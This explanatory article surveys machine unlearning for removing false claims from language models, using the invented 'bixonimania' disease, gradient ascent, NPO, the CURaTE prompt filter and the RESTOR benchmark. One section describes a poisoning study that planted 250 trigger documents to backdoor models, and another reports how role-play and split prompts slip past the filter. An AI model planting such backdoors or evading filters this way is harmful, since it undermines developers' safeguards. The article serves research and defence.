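# Removing misinformation from language models by unlearning, and the problem of defining what is false

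## How false claims enter a language model and what unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Researchers first pursued it to protect privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, recounts that developers have since wanted to remove copyrighted books, dangerous technical knowledge, outdated facts, and misinformation as well. For now, misinformation can mean false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it.

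Misinformation fits awkwardly on that list. Someone who wants a home address deleted can point to it, but a false claim appears in many wordings, shares its vocabulary with true statements, and counts as false only because someone has judged it false. This raises the questions of whether unlearning can remove false claims without damaging closely related true knowledge, and how to decide which claims are false enough to remove.

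### What a model takes from its training text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens in a first stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much smaller collections, such as questions paired with good answers.

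No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence changes the weights by the same rule as a true one.

Each training passage changes a great many weights slightly, and each weight is shaped by a great many passages, so there is no single entry such as "capital of Australia: Canberra" for an engineer to delete. Liu gives the example of the association between Joe Biden and the US presidency, which a model learns from news articles, books, casual messages and blog posts. Removing any one of those texts would change almost nothing. It is also unclear how far the removal should reach. Liu asks whether unlearning Biden entails unlearning the color of Biden's cat.

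Since there is nothing to look up, a definition of what it means for a model to "hold" a false claim has to go by behaviour. A model holds a false claim if it gives a high probability to answers that assert the claim, across many different questions on which the claim bears. For a claim *c* and a set of questions *Q*, one can write this as an average:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P(\text{the answer asserts } c \mid q)$$

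The minimum score is a matter of choice, and the variety of the questions matters more. A question about the symptoms of a disease with an invented name presupposes that the disease exists, so a model may make up symptoms even if the name appears nowhere in its training data. If the model also mentions the disease when a user describes only sore eyes, that is much better evidence that it holds the claim.

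### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran something close to this test with a disease she had invented. Bixonimania supposedly discolored the eyelids and was caused by blue light from screens. She and her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March. In April and May they added two papers to a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review.

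Anyone who read the papers could have spotted the hoax. The April paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), reports 92% accuracy at detecting the disease and then calls this impressive, "as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements list a professor at the Starfleet Academy, for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for funding. The May paper, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The name was also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

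Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot wrote in April 2024 that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive blue light. ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms fitted it. Some answers responded to direct questions about bixonimania, others to questions about eyelid color and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström described the second kind in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

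The claim then appeared in the journal *Cureus*, in Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. The article reported on 250 real patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM), and its discussion section called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. According to the notice, published under the same three names as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the authors disagree with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server withdrew the May paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content". That paper is now listed as Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep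 (2024), *Withdrawn*.

OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. That may well be true on average, but when *Nature*'s reporter tried ChatGPT in 2026, it called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" in one answer and presented it as real in another a few days later. Nobody has counted how many users received the false diagnosis. A widely shared thread in May 2026 put the number at 40 million, but as aicentral points out in *Bixonimania*, that was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health in a day.

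### Training or live search

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to follow a false claim through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that she knew developers train on, and people often tell the story as one about training data. The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from somewhere else. Copilot and Gemini were describing bixonimania in April 2024, at most about six weeks after the first blog post. Pretraining a large model and preparing it for release takes months, so the models in use that April had very likely finished pretraining before the word existed.

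Live web search explains the speed better. When a user asks a question, a chatbot with search fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses both the question and the pages to compose an answer. Engineers call this retrieval. Such products were already common. Willison (2024), in *13th January 2024*, compared Perplexity, which by then ran its own crawlers and search index, with the search assistants from Microsoft Bing and Google. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, reports an answer from Perplexity that put the number of sufferers at 90,000 worldwide. The April preprint gives a rate of one person in 90,000, or about 89,000 people in a world of eight billion. Whether the model did the division or garbled the figure, the preprint's text was probably in its input.

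The two routes are hard to separate for later answers. Models that finished training in 2025 may have been trained on the preprints, the *Cureus* article and pages that repeated them. Columbia Journalism Review also found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, which could explain why ChatGPT's answer changed within days. The obvious test is to switch search off and ask again, ideally with one model trained before March 2024 and one trained well after. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports such a test. aicentral states that training pipelines took in the papers, but offers no evidence. The difference matters because unlearning changes only the weights, so it will not stop a false answer that comes from a page the chatbot has just fetched.

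### How few documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a handful of planted pages can change a large model's weights when the training data contains far more ordinary text. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

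The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment on a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

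These experiments measured gibberish and language switching, neither of which is a false claim as defined above. The trigger was also a string with no other use, so no clean documents trained the model against the association. Training data contains a huge amount of accurate text about vaccines, so 250 documents making a false claim about them might have very little effect. An invented word like "bixonimania" is closer to the trigger, since nobody had written anything true about it. The result therefore makes it plausible that a small campaign could plant a fictitious disease in a model's weights. Still, two blog posts and two preprints are far fewer than 250 documents, which is one more reason to suspect that the early answers came from search.

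### The retrained model as the ideal

The cleanest way to remove a false claim from a model's weights is to take the text it came from out of the training data and train again from the beginning. Unlearning is defined in terms of this retrained model. Liu describes its goal as a model that is equivalent to the retrained one, or at least behaves like it. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the full training data and *F* the part to remove, the original model is *A*(*D*) and the ideal is *A*(*D* ∖ *F*). An unlearning method starts from *A*(*D*) and tries to get close to *A*(*D* ∖ *F*) without running *A* again.

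Developers rarely delete the false text and retrain the model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Finding the text is also a large job. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. A scheme called SISA reduces the cost of retraining by splitting the data into *N* parts and training a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. But the developer has to set this up before training starts, and Lizzo and Heck judge it rarely practical for modern language models.

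Without a retrained model, there is also nothing to compare the unlearned model with. A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 was able to make this comparison because it used small image classifiers. Entrants had to turn a network trained on face photographs into 512 unlearned versions, which the organisers compared with 512 networks retrained without the photographs to be forgotten. Liu reports that, on the organisers' measure, retraining scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and simple gradient ascent, which is training in reverse on the unwanted examples, about 0.06. The winning entry therefore got a good part of the way to retraining's score, but on networks far smaller than a language model.

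The ideal has a further weakness for false claims, because a model that is ignorant of a claim can still answer questions about it inaccurately. A model retrained without any text on bixonimania might say that it does not recognise the word, or it might guess at a disease from the sound of the name. Liu notes more generally that developers often cannot know how a retrained model would answer such questions, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good outcome.

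### What else a developer could do

Data filtering removes unwanted documents before training, when removal takes the fewest resources. Companies train new models regularly, so they can save up deletions for the next one, but filtering does not change a model already in use.

Knowledge editing changes a particular association in a trained model and requires a replacement for it. To correct the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, the developer must supply "Canberra". Unlearning requires only the text to be forgotten. This is an advantage when nobody has written down the right answer, or when no right answer of the expected kind exists, as with the cause of bixonimania, an invented disease.

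Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions. The claim can stay in the weights, and a question phrased in an unexpected way may bring it out. Liu describes an even lighter version, in which the developer instructs the model to pretend not to know something. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model better sources when it answers. This helps as long as the sources are sound, which they were not in the bixonimania case.

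Most current unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains examples that help preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. For bixonimania, the forget set might hold questions and answers that treat the disease as real, and the retain set might hold questions about conjunctivitis, eye strain and ordinary dark circles. Lizzo and Heck warn that plain fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities while suppressing one behaviour, and the retain set is meant to limit that damage.

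Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experimenters use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. They freeze a weight matrix *W*₀ and add a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, so that an input *x* now gives

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. Experimenters can train such an adapter to make the model less likely to produce the forget set, or they can train it to reproduce the forget set and then subtract it from the model.

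After unlearning, someone has to check whether the claim is gone, which can mean reading thousands of free-form answers. Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, for this. Souly and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o to sort answers into compliance and refusal when they repeated their poisoning experiments in fine-tuning. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but a judge that marks answers for truth may have learned the same false claim as the model under test. A chatbot that described bixonimania as a real disease, for example, would have passed answers it should have failed. Experimenters therefore usually give the judge a reference answer, which a person has to settle beforehand.

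## How unlearning algorithms make a claim less likely

Each step of fine-tuning makes a number called the loss a little smaller. In ordinary training, the loss for an answer *y* to a question *x* is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

In unlearning, the developer wants the false answer to become improbable while everything else stays the same, so the loss usually has two parts. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, write it as

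$$\min_{\theta}\; L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and "min" means that training adjusts them to make the sum small. *D_f* is the forget set and *D_r* is the retain set. The forget term *L_f* falls as the forget-set answers become less probable. The retain term *L_r* falls as the model does better on the retain set. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the retain term counts. The retain set has no effect if λ is zero, but a very large λ keeps the model from changing much, so the false claim stays.

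The formula does not refer to truth. In the bixonimania example, the retain set holds questions about conjunctivitis. Swapping the forget and retain sets would make the same algorithm remove the facts about conjunctivitis and protect the claims about the invented disease.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent uses the forget term alone:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0$$

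The symbol 𝔼 means an average, here over the forget set. The formula is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, which is why *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats the method as the general objective without its retain term. Training on a text moved the weights in one direction, and the hope is that moving them in the opposite direction will roughly undo that training.

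Gradient ascent does not push less hard as the false answer becomes less likely. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every possible token, and the slope of log *p* with respect to a token's own score is 1 − *p*. In ordinary training, *p* rises toward 1, so the slope approaches 0 and the weights settle. In gradient ascent, *p* falls toward 0, so the slope grows from 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 to 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 and stays near 1 after that. The loss also has no minimum, because log *p* can fall without limit. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the false answer, and the model uses those same weights for other answers.

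Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark that exposes this damage. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. An unlearning method then has to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the researchers could also train a comparison model on only the remaining authors and be sure it had no information about the removed ones. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models' answers about the removed authors. A value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference.

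Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent on this benchmark with the model Llama-2-7B-chat. When they trained the model to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply, and the model ended up writing gibberish. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports a similar problem with image classifiers, where gradient ascent either broke the model or barely changed it for most forget sets.

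A broken model can even pass the forgetting test. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that writes random words may give similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so resemble the comparison model, which has learned nothing that would make the right ones more likely. They therefore always report forget quality together with "model utility", a combined score for what the model can still do.

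### Gradient difference and KL divergence

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first average makes the forget-set answers less likely, and the second makes the retain-set answers more likely. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, this worked better than gradient ascent alone, but the two effects did not settle into a balance. They describe a "zig-zag" in which utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then slowly rose again while forget quality declined.

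The retain term also doesn't fully protect the knowledge it is meant to preserve. When Maini and colleagues removed 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the remaining authors got much worse, even though the retain examples were about those authors. To limit computation, they drew one retain example for each forget example. The forget set had 200 question-answer pairs, so five passes used at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retain pairs. A developer removing a false medical claim would find this problem harder, because nobody has a complete list of the medical knowledge worth keeping.

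The KL-divergence method replaces the second average with a comparison to the original model. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution *Q* is from another, *P*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The unlearning loss is then

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

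Gradient difference trains on the retain text itself, whereas this method keeps all of the model's predictions at each point in that text close to the original model's. This preserves more of the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the original model tends toward the false claim in some retain passage, the KL term will preserve that tendency.

The forget half of the KL method is still plain gradient ascent, so it still has no limit on how far it can lower the probability of the text to be forgotten. After two passes of this method, one model in *TOFU* answered a question about an invented author's future plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

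The KL method differs between papers. In *TOFU*, it minimises divergence from the original model on the retain set, while in *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024), it maximises that divergence on the forget set. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that maximising divergence on the forget set is a poor goal. Gradient ascent drove this divergence to very large values as the model collapsed, while the models that forgot best had a moderate, stable divergence and still wrote fluent sentences.

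### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from a method for teaching models which answers people prefer. In that method, direct preference optimization, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each question, and training raises the first relative to the second. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rejected answer. Let *r* be the present probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability under the original model, and let *b* be a positive constant. Their loss is

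$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{b})\big]$$

As *r* approaches zero this loss approaches zero too, so it has a floor. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\;\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The last factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so for each example NPO updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent. NPO scales this update by a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability has already fallen.

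| *r* | Gradient ascent | NPO, *b* = 1 | NPO, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

With *b* = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets about one fiftieth of its original weight. If the answer starts to become more likely again, the weight rises. The very small *r* in the last row can result from moderate changes to individual tokens, because *r* applies to the whole answer. If each token in a twenty-token answer becomes half as likely, *r* is about one in a million. A small *b* keeps some weight on long answers, but it also makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent, and the two gradients become the same as *b* approaches zero.

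Zhang and colleagues proved how much the weight matters in a simple case, a logistic regression with few and nearly unrelated forget examples. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, it grows like the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 would roughly double it instead of multiplying it by 100. A language model is very different from a logistic regression, but NPO also did better in the experiments on invented authors. When the task was to remove 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO got forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

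The researchers were surprised that the retain term helped with forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality improved as they raised the retain weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they raised it to 5. They conjecture that the retain examples preserve the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong details. A model that never saw the data would do much the same when asked about an invented author, but this would be a bad result for a false medical claim, because the model would fluently state different wrong details.

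NPO can stop unlearning too soon. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO, which trades some removal for stability. Yin and colleagues explain that once NPO has mostly stopped lowering a suppressed token's probability, the retain term determines where the model ends up, usually short of where a retrained model would be. A little more training on some of the forgotten examples can then bring back much of the rest.

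*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to NPO's use of the original model as a reference. One reason this can matter is that *r* starts at 1 for every example, so a claim the original model gave a low probability gets the same initial weight as one it gave a high probability. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model. *BLADE* (2026) gives the forget term a floor in another way. Its loss pushes the model to be less certain about the next token, and this push becomes exactly zero once uncertainty passes a set level.

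Researchers have also applied these objectives to false content. *OFFSIDE* (2025) applies gradient difference, the KL method and NPO to misinformation in models that process images and text. Rezaei and colleagues planted false facts about famous people and found that NPO usually restored the correct answers, while gradient ascent did not.

### Intercepting the question

A developer can avoid gradient ascent through refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to every forget-set question. This is more stable because it is ordinary training on new answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that such models also said they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) points out that the claim can also stay in the weights.

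In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) move the refusal outside the model. A small second model turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To train it, they had a language model write a paraphrase of each of 6,000 ordinary questions, along with similar-looking questions that have different answers. Training moved each question's embedding closer to that of its paraphrase and further from those of the similar-looking questions.

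Once the chatbot is in use, CURaTE stores an embedding of every question the developer wants blocked. It compares each user's prompt with the stored questions. If the similarity to the closest match reaches a threshold (0.8 in the test on false information), the user gets a refusal from a prepared list. Otherwise the prompt goes to the language model, whose weights never change.

For that test, Bae and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They put all the questions into the forget set, in three batches, and tested the system on paraphrases. They also wrote lookalike questions that the system should still answer. One forget-set question asks which EU countries have big oil reserves, for example, and its lookalike asks which are known for producing wine. The scores after the third batch, with Llama-2-7B-chat, were:

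| Method | Similarity to a refusal | Lookalike questions | General common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| O3 (a trained adapter with a detector) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| CURaTE | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With all three methods, the model refused almost everything it was supposed to refuse, and CURaTE harmed its other answers far less. Bae and colleagues describe CURaTE's preservation of knowledge as near perfect. The common-sense score fits that description, but the score on the lookalikes does not, since it fell by about 15%. The first column measures word overlap with the closest refusal phrase, so the original model's 0.54 does not mean it refused half the questions.

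Bae and colleagues count refusals as success because, if they had rewarded answers for differing from a particular false answer, a model could have scored well by giving a different false one. This reasoning is sound, but it means a model can succeed without giving a true answer, even though many TruthfulQA questions have one and the original model may have known it. A user who asks about oil reserves and gets a refusal avoids a misconception but doesn't learn the answer. Counting refusals as success also excluded gradient ascent and NPO from the comparison, since neither trains a model toward a particular reply.

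### Whether interception is removal

Bae and colleagues call their approach "behavioral unlearning" and contrast it with "parametric" methods, which change the weights. They argue that what matters in practice is whether the system outputs the flagged information and how quickly the developer can stop it. Their case is strong on speed, since in a test with personal information CURaTE processed a batch of requests in 0.04 seconds, while the parametric methods took between 3 and 5.5 minutes.

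Interception, however, does not meet the definition of unlearning used so far. A model retrained without a false claim would answer related questions normally, while CURaTE refuses them. The filter also checks only the prompt. If the stored questions all mention bixonimania by name, a prompt describing sore eyes and long hours at a screen may match none of them, and the model can then suggest the disease as before. Lizzo and Heck note that add-on modules of this sort leave the underlying parameters intact, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get the claim.

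Users can also get around the filter by disguising a question. At a threshold of 0.8, CURaTE caught 78% of personal-information requests framed as role-play, but only 41% of those split into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and over 65%, but a lower threshold also makes the filter more likely to block innocent questions.

Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either, because retraining can easily restore an unlearned answer. But a weight change can affect answers to questions that nobody thought to list. Interception is better suited to blocking known questions quickly, perhaps while the developer works on the model itself.

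### Different objectives for different targets

The methods so far treat every forget set the same way, whatever text it contains. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested this assumption on dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity and on toxic language, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One technique for removing dangerous knowledge, adapted from an existing method, changes the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and predicting the next token. Training steers the representations of text in the forget set toward a random direction and keeps those of text in the retain set close to their original values. The same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3% when applied to toxic language.

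They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers, the successive stages of the model's computation, to find the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions differed a good deal from layer to layer, so a single target could not cover them all. A new objective that reduced the toxic direction separately at nine layers cut toxicity by 6–24% across the four models.

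The comparison supports tailoring the unlearning objective to the kind of content being removed, but the tailored methods did not work reliably on every model. On a score that multiplies forgetting by remaining ability, the dangerous-knowledge method improved three of the four models but lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 0.29 to zero. The toxicity method improved all four, two of them by only 0.02.

Atil and colleagues did not test false claims, so extending their argument to misinformation is an inference. A false claim resembles dangerous knowledge in that both involve particular associations between things, while toxicity is more a manner of speaking. Unlearning has worked if a model gives a confused answer about making a pathogen, but a user who asks for the capital of Australia still needs to be told "Canberra". An objective for that claim should make "Sydney" less likely without damaging the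 model's knowledge of Australia. For bixonimania, which has no true cause to restore, it would be enough for the model not to recognise the word.

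## Forgetting a false answer and recovering the true one

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one, so if an unlearning method makes a false answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. A developer removing a false claim hopes the true answer will gain the most, but neither gradient ascent nor NPO has a term that rewards this.

### Where the probability goes

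Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question: the false one, the true one and some other wrong one. The softmax function turns its raw scores for them, called logits (*z*), into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Now apply one gradient-ascent step of size 2 directly to the logits. The changes are

$$\Delta z_{\text{false}} = -2\,(1 - p_{\text{false}}), \qquad \Delta z_i = +2\,p_i \ \text{ for each other answer}$$

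A more likely answer therefore gets a bigger boost than an unlikely one. If the probabilities begin at 0.60 (false), 0.25 (true) and 0.15 (other), the false answer's logit falls by 0.8, while the true answer's rises by 0.5 and the other answer's by 0.3. The table shows the result for this model (A) and for a model that starts with less probability on the true answer (B).

| | False | True | Other |
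|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| after 1 step | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| after 3 steps | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model B, start | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| after 1 step | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| after 3 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both models stop giving the false answer. Model A then gives the true answer, but model B gives a different false one. By the third step, the probability of the true answer in model B has dropped from 0.05 to 0.003, although the loss never targeted that answer.

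*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Each update moves probability from the less likely answers to the most likely one, and the effect gets stronger as the suppressed answer becomes rarer. In model A, for instance, the other wrong answer gains probability in the first step but loses more than half of it in the third. A developer who continues unlearning after the false answer is gone is mostly strengthening whichever answer was second most likely.

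The model's second most likely answer may even be the false claim in different words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove the fact that an invented author writes her books in English. The model stopped producing the original sentence but answered "She mainly writes in English."

Real training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so lowering the logit of one false answer also shifts the logits of other answers, in ways the formula above does not predict. The calculation also can't explain why NPO and gradient ascent behave so differently in practice, since their first steps are identical.

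### The RESTOR experiment

To test whether a real model recovers the true answer, researchers need questions that it answered correctly before it was trained on the false text. The invented authors in *TOFU* don't allow this test, because no model had learned anything about them beforehand. Rezaei and colleagues instead designed their benchmark, RESTOR, around real people. Their goal, which they call restorative unlearning, is for the model to lose the false answer and return to the one it gave before.

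The researchers took 1,051 facts about 50 people from the database Wikidata, such as birthplaces, occupations and awards, and changed many of them to plausible false values. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. In most versions, each passage also contained up to 25 true facts about unrelated things such as countries and landmarks.

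The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on these passages and then tried to unlearn them. To test the model, they showed it five worked examples of a question type, then asked about the person and sampled three answers. GPT-3.5 marked the answers, and a fact counted as known if at least two of the three were acceptable. The marking was fairly lenient (it accepted "the United Kingdom" when the correct answer was London), and it agreed with human judgement on 94 of 100 checked examples.

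Passages with only false facts lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.8% to 61.5%. Passages that also contained 25 true facts lowered it to 44.5%. Rezaei and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that the longer and more varied passages made the training more effective. A false claim may therefore do more damage in an otherwise accurate document than in a list of falsehoods.

The next table shows the results of each method on this worst-affected model. The middle three columns cover the questions that the original model got right and the corrupted model got wrong. The last column covers questions that both got right. "KL" here is the version that maximises divergence on the forget set.

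| Method | Overall accuracy | True answer recovered | Differently wrong | False answer unchanged | Surviving true answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 63.9% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| KL | 44.7% | 31% | 62% | 7% | 25% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.0% | 19% | 69% | 12% | 31% |

All three methods removed the planted answer about nine times in ten, so they would score almost equally well on a test that only checks for forgetting. But gradient ascent usually put another wrong answer in its place, as in model B. It also destroyed nearly a third of the true answers that had survived the false passages. In one printed example, the original and corrupted models both gave Nelson Mandela's birthplace as Mvezo, but after gradient ascent the answer was Johannesburg.

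NPO did much better, although it used no documents containing the right answers. After training on the false passages, the model described Aaron Burr as a musician with Swiss citizenship. After NPO, it again described him as a lawyer and a US citizen.

The overall accuracy of 63.9%, close to the original 65.8%, makes the restoration look more complete than it was. Unlearning recovered only about 70% of the lost answers, so at least a tenth of the unlearned model's correct answers must have been to questions that the original model got wrong. Some of those could be due to lucky samples or lenient grading. The proportion of lost answers recovered is therefore a better measure of whether unlearning undid the damage.

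### What helps the true answer return

Recovery depended on how accurately the original model had answered that type of question. Rezaei and colleagues grouped the questions by relation, such as country of citizenship or cause of death, and compared the original model's accuracy on each relation with the share of answers that NPO recovered. NPO recovered most answers about citizenship and languages spoken, which the original model had answered accurately. It failed to recover most answers about causes of death and awards, and the model tended to give a new wrong answer instead. This fits the three-answer calculation, in which the true answer replaces the false one only if it already ranks above the other alternatives.

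If the pattern holds for misinformation in general, unlearning will work best on false claims about subjects the model otherwise knows well, and worst on claims about obscure subjects, where users are also least able to notice a new mistake.

The passages in the forget set were full of true statements about other things, and gradient ascent made those less likely along with the false ones. When the researchers gave the methods passages containing only the false facts, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 58.7% after the KL method and from 38.0% to 48.2% after gradient ascent. Accuracy after NPO barely changed, at 62.2%. So with the two cruder methods, it is better to extract the false sentences from a document and unlearn only those. Someone has to identify them first, which was easy here because the researchers had written the falsehoods themselves.

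Gradient ascent can sometimes improve accuracy. In another version, GPT-4 wrote a passage of true facts and then inserted the false ones between its sentences. Planting these passages lowered accuracy to 39.8%. Gradient ascent raised it to 53.3%, and NPO raised it to 62.1%.

Restoration was probably easier in this experiment than it would be for a claim that a model had picked up from the web, because the false training and the unlearning both used low-rank adapters with similar settings and so changed the same small set of parameters. Pretraining spreads a claim's influence across all the weights. Rezaei and colleagues chose similar adapters to see whether a method could reverse a known change.

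The false passages also made the model less accurate about people they did not cover. When the researchers planted false facts about only 25 of the people, accuracy for those people fell from 66.3% to 48.7%, but accuracy for the other 25 fell almost as far, from 65.0% to 50.3%. The model seems to have learned to answer certain types of question wrongly, whoever they were about. NPO may have succeeded partly by reversing this general tendency, which is simpler than recovering hundreds of separate facts.

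### Where restoration failed

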